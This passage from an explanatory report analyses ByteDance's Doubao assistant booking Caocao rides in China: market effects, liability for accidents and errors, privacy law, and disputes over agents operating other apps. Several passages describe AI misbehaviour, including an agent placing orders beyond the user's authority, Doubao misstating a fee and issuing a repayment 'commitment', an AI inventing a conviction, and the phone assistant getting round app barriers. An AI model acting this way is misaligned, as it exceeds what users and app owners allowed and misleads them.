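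This is only weak evidence against TrueView. Doubao's service was live for three weeks of that quarter, in three cities, and Xiaowei was open to few people. Didi also presumably still counts a ride that starts in WeChat as its own order. Its orders could therefore keep growing for years while a growing share of its passengers came from Tencent, and investors would notice only when Tencent raised its price. The share of orders that begin in Didi's own app would be much more informative, but Didi's quarterly figures don't include it.

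How passengers ask for a car would be another good early sign. In both of Didi's examples for WeChat, the passenger asks for "a Didi". As long as people do that, Tencent can't easily send them another company's car. If most people say "get me a car", the assistant can choose the company, and ride companies have to compete for the booking. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance could measure this from their own records, though none seems to have published it.

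Much of what TrueView warns about has already happened to smaller companies such as Caocao, which get most of their rides through aggregators. Assistants may help these companies for a while, because several assistant makers now want a ride company as a partner. Huxiu predicts that each of China's large apps will develop its own agent, rather than one assistant dominating. A ride company that can choose among four assistants can refuse if one of them charges a high fee.

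If Caocao withdrew today, ByteDance would have no rides to offer in Doubao. That gives Caocao some power, but it would lose much of it once ByteDance added a second supplier. If ByteDance could then move orders between the two without losing passengers, that would be strong evidence that ride companies are interchangeable. If assistants raised their commission and ride companies stayed anyway, that would suggest the same.

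If passengers who fail to get a car through Doubao on busy evenings go back to Didi, and still use it the following week, that would suggest that supplying the cars matters more than running the assistant. Ride companies would also appear to have the advantage if assistants started paying them to guarantee cars at rush hour, or if Didi could stay out of Doubao without losing orders in the cities where Doubao offers rides. Didi could already compare its orders in those cities with its orders in similar cities that Doubao has not reached.

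## Who is responsible for mistakes, personal data and access?

Caocao is responsible for the ride, because Chinese transport rules treat the licensed ride-hailing platform as the carrier. ByteDance's responsibility for what Doubao does before the car arrives is much less clear. In the closest reported case, a Chinese court refused to make an AI company pay for a wrong answer, but no reported judgment seems to concern an assistant that booked something. Nobody has reported a lawsuit over a Doubao ride either, so how the general rules would apply to such a ride is partly guesswork.

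### An accident

China's national ride-hailing rules, the Ministry of Transport's *网络预约出租汽车经营服务管理暂行办法* (amended in 2022), define a platform company as a business that builds an online platform and provides ride-hailing through it. Under them, the company must hold a licence and is liable as a carrier, the party that undertakes to transport the passenger. Under the Civil Code, a carrier must compensate a passenger injured during the trip unless the passenger's own health caused the injury, or the carrier proves that the passenger caused it deliberately or through gross negligence.

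A passenger hurt in a car booked through Doubao therefore wouldn't have to prove that Caocao did anything wrong, and the choice of app wouldn't affect that claim. Some cities give passengers more protection. In Ningbo, the platform must compensate the passenger first and settle with the driver or insurer afterwards, according to Phoenix's report *宁波网约车服务细则修改，首次明确聚合平台责任* (2026). But Ningbo isn't one of Doubao's three launch cities.

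ByteDance could share the liability in some cases. Under China's E-Commerce Law, the operator of an online marketplace can be liable if it fails to check the qualifications of a seller whose services affect people's lives or health. ByteDance can easily check that Caocao has a licence, but checking every driver and car would be much harder, and it is unclear whether the law requires an app that only passes on orders to do so.

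### A wrong address

If Doubao picks the wrong exit at Wudaokou and the user confirms the booking without noticing, Caocao's driver will go to the exit given in the order. Caocao has then done what it agreed to do, so the user's complaint is against Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology (春田知韵), the ByteDance business that runs Doubao. Its name appears in the lawsuits over Doubao's answers.

A Hangzhou judgment is the best guide to such a complaint. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI app about applying to a university. The app gave wrong information about the main campus, offered 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected the claim that December, as Gu Guofei (顾国飞) reported in *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责* (2026).

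*AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决* (2026), by Li Qiuling (黎秋玲), summarizes the court's reasoning, which matters more for Doubao than the result. The court treated the AI as a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault. A company doesn't have to check every answer in advance, except for content the law prohibits. It must warn users clearly about the AI's limits and take the technical measures usual in the industry to make it reliable. The court found that this company had done both.

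By that standard, ByteDance would probably win a case about Doubao sending a passenger to the wrong metro exit once, especially since Doubao shows the address before the user confirms. Its case would be weaker if Doubao kept sending people to the same wrong place after complaints, because a court could ask what ByteDance had done to fix the problem. Few passengers would sue over a short extra walk, but someone who missed a flight because of the mistake might.

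Doubao's terms of use also favour the company. They describe its output as for reference only and make users responsible for acting on it, according to China Newsweek in *男子问AI选母亲下葬日* (2026). That wording suits a chatbot better than a booking service, because Doubao gives users a "confirm" button to act on what it has just written. The Civil Code also invalidates standard terms that unreasonably relieve the company of liability.

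Two users have already sued over Doubao's answers. In one case, reported by Caitongshe (财通社) in *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), Doubao told an air traveller that cancelling a ticket would cost 5%. The fee was 40%, and the traveller lost 600 yuan. Doubao then produced a "letter of commitment" promising to repay the money if the traveller couldn't recover it.

In the other case, a man surnamed Shi buried his mother on a date that Doubao had recommended and later called unsuitable. A relative was badly hurt in a road accident soon afterwards, and the family blamed the date. Shi argued that Doubao's standard terms were unfair and its warnings too general, while the operator denied any fault. A court in Jiashan county has heard the case, but no judgment appears to have been reported. A lawyer told China Newsweek that Shi would struggle to prove both fault and a link between the answer and the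 harm.

The ticket case is much closer to a taxi booking than the burial-date case is, because the loss is a definite sum and follows directly from the answer. A judgment in it would therefore be more useful to Doubao's passengers.

However, a court found against Baidu after its AI invented a criminal conviction for a lawyer, according to the Sina video report *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？* (2026). This is consistent with the Hangzhou judgment because the lawyer's claim concerned reputation, which the law protects as a right, while Liang claimed only money. A passenger seeking compensation for a wasted fare would also be claiming only money.

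### A car nobody wanted

An unwanted booking is a different problem because the user may never have agreed to it. The Hangzhou court held that an AI can't make a binding promise, and that in the circumstances its offer of 100,000 yuan didn't count as the company's promise either. A court would probably treat a taxi order differently, because ByteDance and Caocao built the connection so that Doubao could place real orders, and a driver sets off in response.

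Official guidelines on agents issued in May 2026 require an agent's actions to stay within what the user has authorised, according to Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026). This requirement doesn't settle who pays for the car if the agent exceeds that authority.

An associate professor of law at Wuhan University argues in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) that what an AI agent does on a user's instructions should count as the user's own act, though the software has no legal standing. If courts treat AI agents like human agents under the Civil Code, a booking outside those instructions wouldn't normally bind the user. The code makes an exception where the other side had good reason to believe the agent had authority. Caocao could rely on that exception if the order looked like any other, and the user would then have to recover the money from ByteDance.

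Resolving a disputed order would depend largely on records. If the user denies pressing "confirm", ByteDance's logs should show whether the app received a tap or sent the order without one. The user has little more than the chat history. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood, told a seminar that companies making agents should keep complete logs of what the agents do, as Ning Jiayan (宁佳彦) reported in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (2026). Users would also need a right to see those logs.

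### Does Doubao count as an aggregator?

The official definition of an aggregator may cover Doubao, although it has only one supplier and so isn't an aggregator in the ordinary sense. An April 2023 notice from five government departments covers platforms that work with ride-hailing companies, deal with passengers, match supply with demand and jointly provide the service, according to Hunan Daily (湖南日报) (2023). Draft city rules from Jingdezhen use almost the same words. Neither text sets a minimum number of suppliers, and the Chinese wording could mean one company or several.

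Doubao clearly works with a ride-hailing company and deals with passengers. It also shows the offers, displays the order and handles payment, which suggests that it jointly provides the service. The case for this is weakest on matching, because Caocao finds the driver. Hunan Daily's explanation also counts against it, since it describes aggregators as combining many platforms for "one-tap" hailing.

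No transport authority appears to have said publicly how it classifies Doubao. The ministry named seven aggregators in its figures for July 2026, including Amap, Baidu and Meituan, according to *截至7月底全国402家网约车平台公司取得经营许可* (2026) by China News Service's Jingwei (中新经纬). Doubao was not among them, but it was still testing its service at the time. If a later list includes Doubao, that would be strong evidence that the ministry considers it an aggregator.

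The classification affects a company's duties. In Ningbo, an aggregator must check its partners and may not connect a platform that lacks a local licence. The drivers and cars must also have permits. The ministry's 2022 rules on ride-hailing data also require any platform that jointly provides rides to send data to the authorities.

Permits are a problem in Beijing, one of the cities where Doubao offers taxi booking. In July, Beijing ranked last of 36 major cities for the share of orders in which both driver and car had permits, while Hangzhou ranked fourth. Caocao ranked sixth among the ten largest platforms. If ByteDance had to ensure that Caocao sent only properly licensed drivers, it would have the most work to do in Beijing.

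### What a booking reveals

Booking a ride requires a few personal details, and Doubao can learn others from the conversation. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats some of these details as sensitive because their misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. The classifications below are likely readings of the law, not official rulings on Doubao.

| Information | Use in a booking | Likely status |
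|---|---|---|
| Pickup point | Tells the driver where to stop | Ordinary for one trip, but a history of movements is sensitive |
| Destination | Sets the route and fare | Ordinary, unless it reveals something such as medical treatment |
| Phone number | Lets the driver reach the passenger | Ordinary |
| Wheelchair use or difficulty walking | Selects an accessible car | Sensitive |
| Past preferences | Saves repeating them, but isn't needed for the ride | Usually ordinary |

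Under the law, a company may use personal information without consent if it needs the information to carry out a contract with the person, which covers much of an ordinary booking. Where the company relies on consent, the person must give it freely and understand what they are agreeing to. They may withdraw it later, and the company must ask again if it changes the purpose or the kind of information it uses.

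Separate consent is stricter because the company must ask about one specific use on its own, not as part of a general agreement. The law requires this for sensitive information, and for passing personal information to another company that will decide for itself how to use it. In the second case, the company sharing the information must also tell the user who the recipient is, how to contact it, what it will receive and why. Lawyers can argue over whether separate consent is necessary when the booking couldn't happen without sharing the information. Asking for consent on a short screen that names Caocao and lists the details it will receive would avoid the argument.

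The request for location access in the June trial may not be enough consent to share personal data. Permission to read the phone's position does not necessarily cover sending it to Caocao, and it does not cover information about a disability mentioned in the chat.

Accessible cars are the hardest case for privacy because Doubao recommends one when a user mentions a wheelchair, which means using sensitive information before the user has asked for a ride. The information may also be about someone else, who hasn't agreed to its use. Doubao could reduce the problem by asking "Do you need an accessible car?" and sending Caocao only the type of car, not the conversation. Even then, Caocao could infer from the order that someone in the party probably has difficulty walking.

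Saving a passenger's preferences needs its own justification, because Caocao can complete a ride without knowing what car temperature the passenger liked last time. According to Shenzhen News, the Doubao phone assistant records ride preferences and reuses them. Shenzhen News doesn't say which company stores them or whether users can turn this off.

Coverage of the September launch doesn't describe the two companies' privacy terms on data sharing or how long each company keeps the data. Passengers can check the terms to see whether Doubao names Caocao as a recipient, which details it sends, and whether either company may use those details for advertising or to train models.

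The national ride-hailing rules require platform companies to store the personal information and business data they collect on servers in mainland China, and to keep it for at least two years. Deleting a chat in Doubao therefore won't delete Caocao's record of the ride. ByteDance's copy falls under the general rule that information should be kept no longer than its purpose requires. Chi's advice to keep full logs is in tension with that rule, because the logs would contain much of the same information.

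The same transport rules limit what Caocao may send back to Doubao. They forbid a platform from giving third parties a passenger's or driver's name, contact details, location or route, except to help the authorities with inspections or criminal investigations. Doubao's order page shows the driver's details and the car's position, so Caocao must be sending at least some of this information. The companies could argue that Doubao is helping to provide the ride and so isn't a third party, but that would make it harder to deny that Doubao is an aggregator.

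### Whose permission does an agent need?

Caocao has agreed to take orders from the Doubao app, so access is not in dispute for those rides. It is in dispute for ByteDance's phone assistant, which can also use simulated taps to operate apps whose owners haven't agreed to it. Many app companies want "double authorisation", under which an agent needs consent from both the user and the app's owner.

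No Chinese statute contains such a general rule. The requirement comes from court decisions about companies that took users' data from other platforms. The best known is a 2016 judgment in which the social network Weibo beat Maimai, a professional networking app. The Wuhan article explains that judges derived the requirement from the broad fair-competition clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, when no more specific law existed. It treats those decisions as remedies for particular disputes, not as a licence system for every agent.

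A 2025 revision of that law deals with data directly. Article 13 forbids a business to use fraud, coercion, ways around technical protections, or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The Wuhan author argues that lawmakers in this way chose to punish bad conduct instead of requiring permission beforehand.

This is a reasonable reading, but it leaves app companies a great deal of power. If Didi put up a technical barrier against agents and the Doubao phone assistant got round it, Didi could argue that Article 13 forbids this. At the Fudan University law school seminar, Chi said courts should weigh the benefit to users, the harm to competition and whether a gentler technical solution existed. Chi rejected both the idea that getting round a barrier is always illegal and the idea that whatever the user wants is legitimate.

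The best argument for requiring only the user's consent is that the user is already allowed to press the same button. It seems odd for a tap to become unlawful because an assistant makes it on the user's instructions, particularly if the user finds the screen hard to operate. According to Ning, the experts broadly agreed that everyday errands shouldn't need the app's consent, but accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive tasks. This agreement is less impressive because none of the speakers Ning quotes represented a large consumer app.

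Both articles cite a US case that gives them limited support. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops through the user's own Amazon account. The court reasoned that the user was the one visiting Amazon. But it was interpreting a computer-crime law, which courts read narrowly because it carries criminal penalties. A Chinese court would instead be deciding whether the competition was fair.

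An agent that works across many apps raises real security concerns, because it collects information that used to be spread among them and its rapid automated activity can look like fraud or hide it. Comparing fares in three taxi apps does little harm, but an agent that books in all three and keeps the first car to arrive wastes two drivers' time. A ride company has good reason to block such bookings even if the user has agreed to them.

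The objection is that companies can use security as an excuse to keep out competitors. Two of the seminar's speakers, the lawyer Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, chief legal officer of the software company Fadada, said commercial interests were the more realistic reason for many blocks. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law thought a dominant platform could break antitrust law by refusing agents without good reason. But Jiang noted that dominance is hard to prove in China.

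Alipay's assistant, Abao, reads the screens of merchants' mini-programs and simulates taps in them unless the merchant takes steps to prevent it, according to Zhang Ying (张颖) in *阿宝、小微和豆包：不同AI智能体的"同意"保险与尺度* (2026). A platform that does this can hardly argue that simulated taps are always unsafe, though it could still object to an outside agent that it can't supervise.

### From the blocked preview to SAEP

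The conflict became public in December 2025, within days of the phone assistant's preview. Users reported that WeChat showed unusual-login warnings or logged them out. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks were probably responsible. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps, in some games and for collecting rewards.

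According to Zhang, developers can use SAEP in the consumer version to set seven kinds of restriction on a whole app, particular pages or particular tasks. For example, they can ban the assistant altogether, block screenshots and simulated input, or stop it from deleting or publishing things. A ride company could in principle let the assistant look up a fare but not place an order.

ByteDance gave developers 30 days' notice from 14 September. During that time, the assistant would complete tasks only in the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose owners had agreed, such as Caocao. Afterwards, ByteDance planned to let it complete tasks in apps whose owners hadn't replied, starting with the apps it considered less risky.

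SAEP therefore treats silence roughly as permission, while WeChat's assistant requires developers to opt in. Zhang doubts that SAEP's approach is legally safe, because the Civil Code counts silence as agreement only where the law provides for it, the parties have agreed to it or it is their established practice. None of these conditions applies to a small taxi company that never saw the notice. ByteDance could reply that the user's consent is enough without the company's, which brings the argument back to double authorisation.

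A national standard may eventually settle some of this. In July 2026, China's standards authority approved a project to draft mandatory security requirements for agents offered to the public, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), carried by Xinhua. The project covers agents that exceed their permissions or misuse tools, but the announcement doesn't mention whether an app must consent. Until the standard or a court ruling resolves that question, a ride company that doesn't want the phone assistant in its app would be wise to refuse explicitly instead of ignoring the notice.
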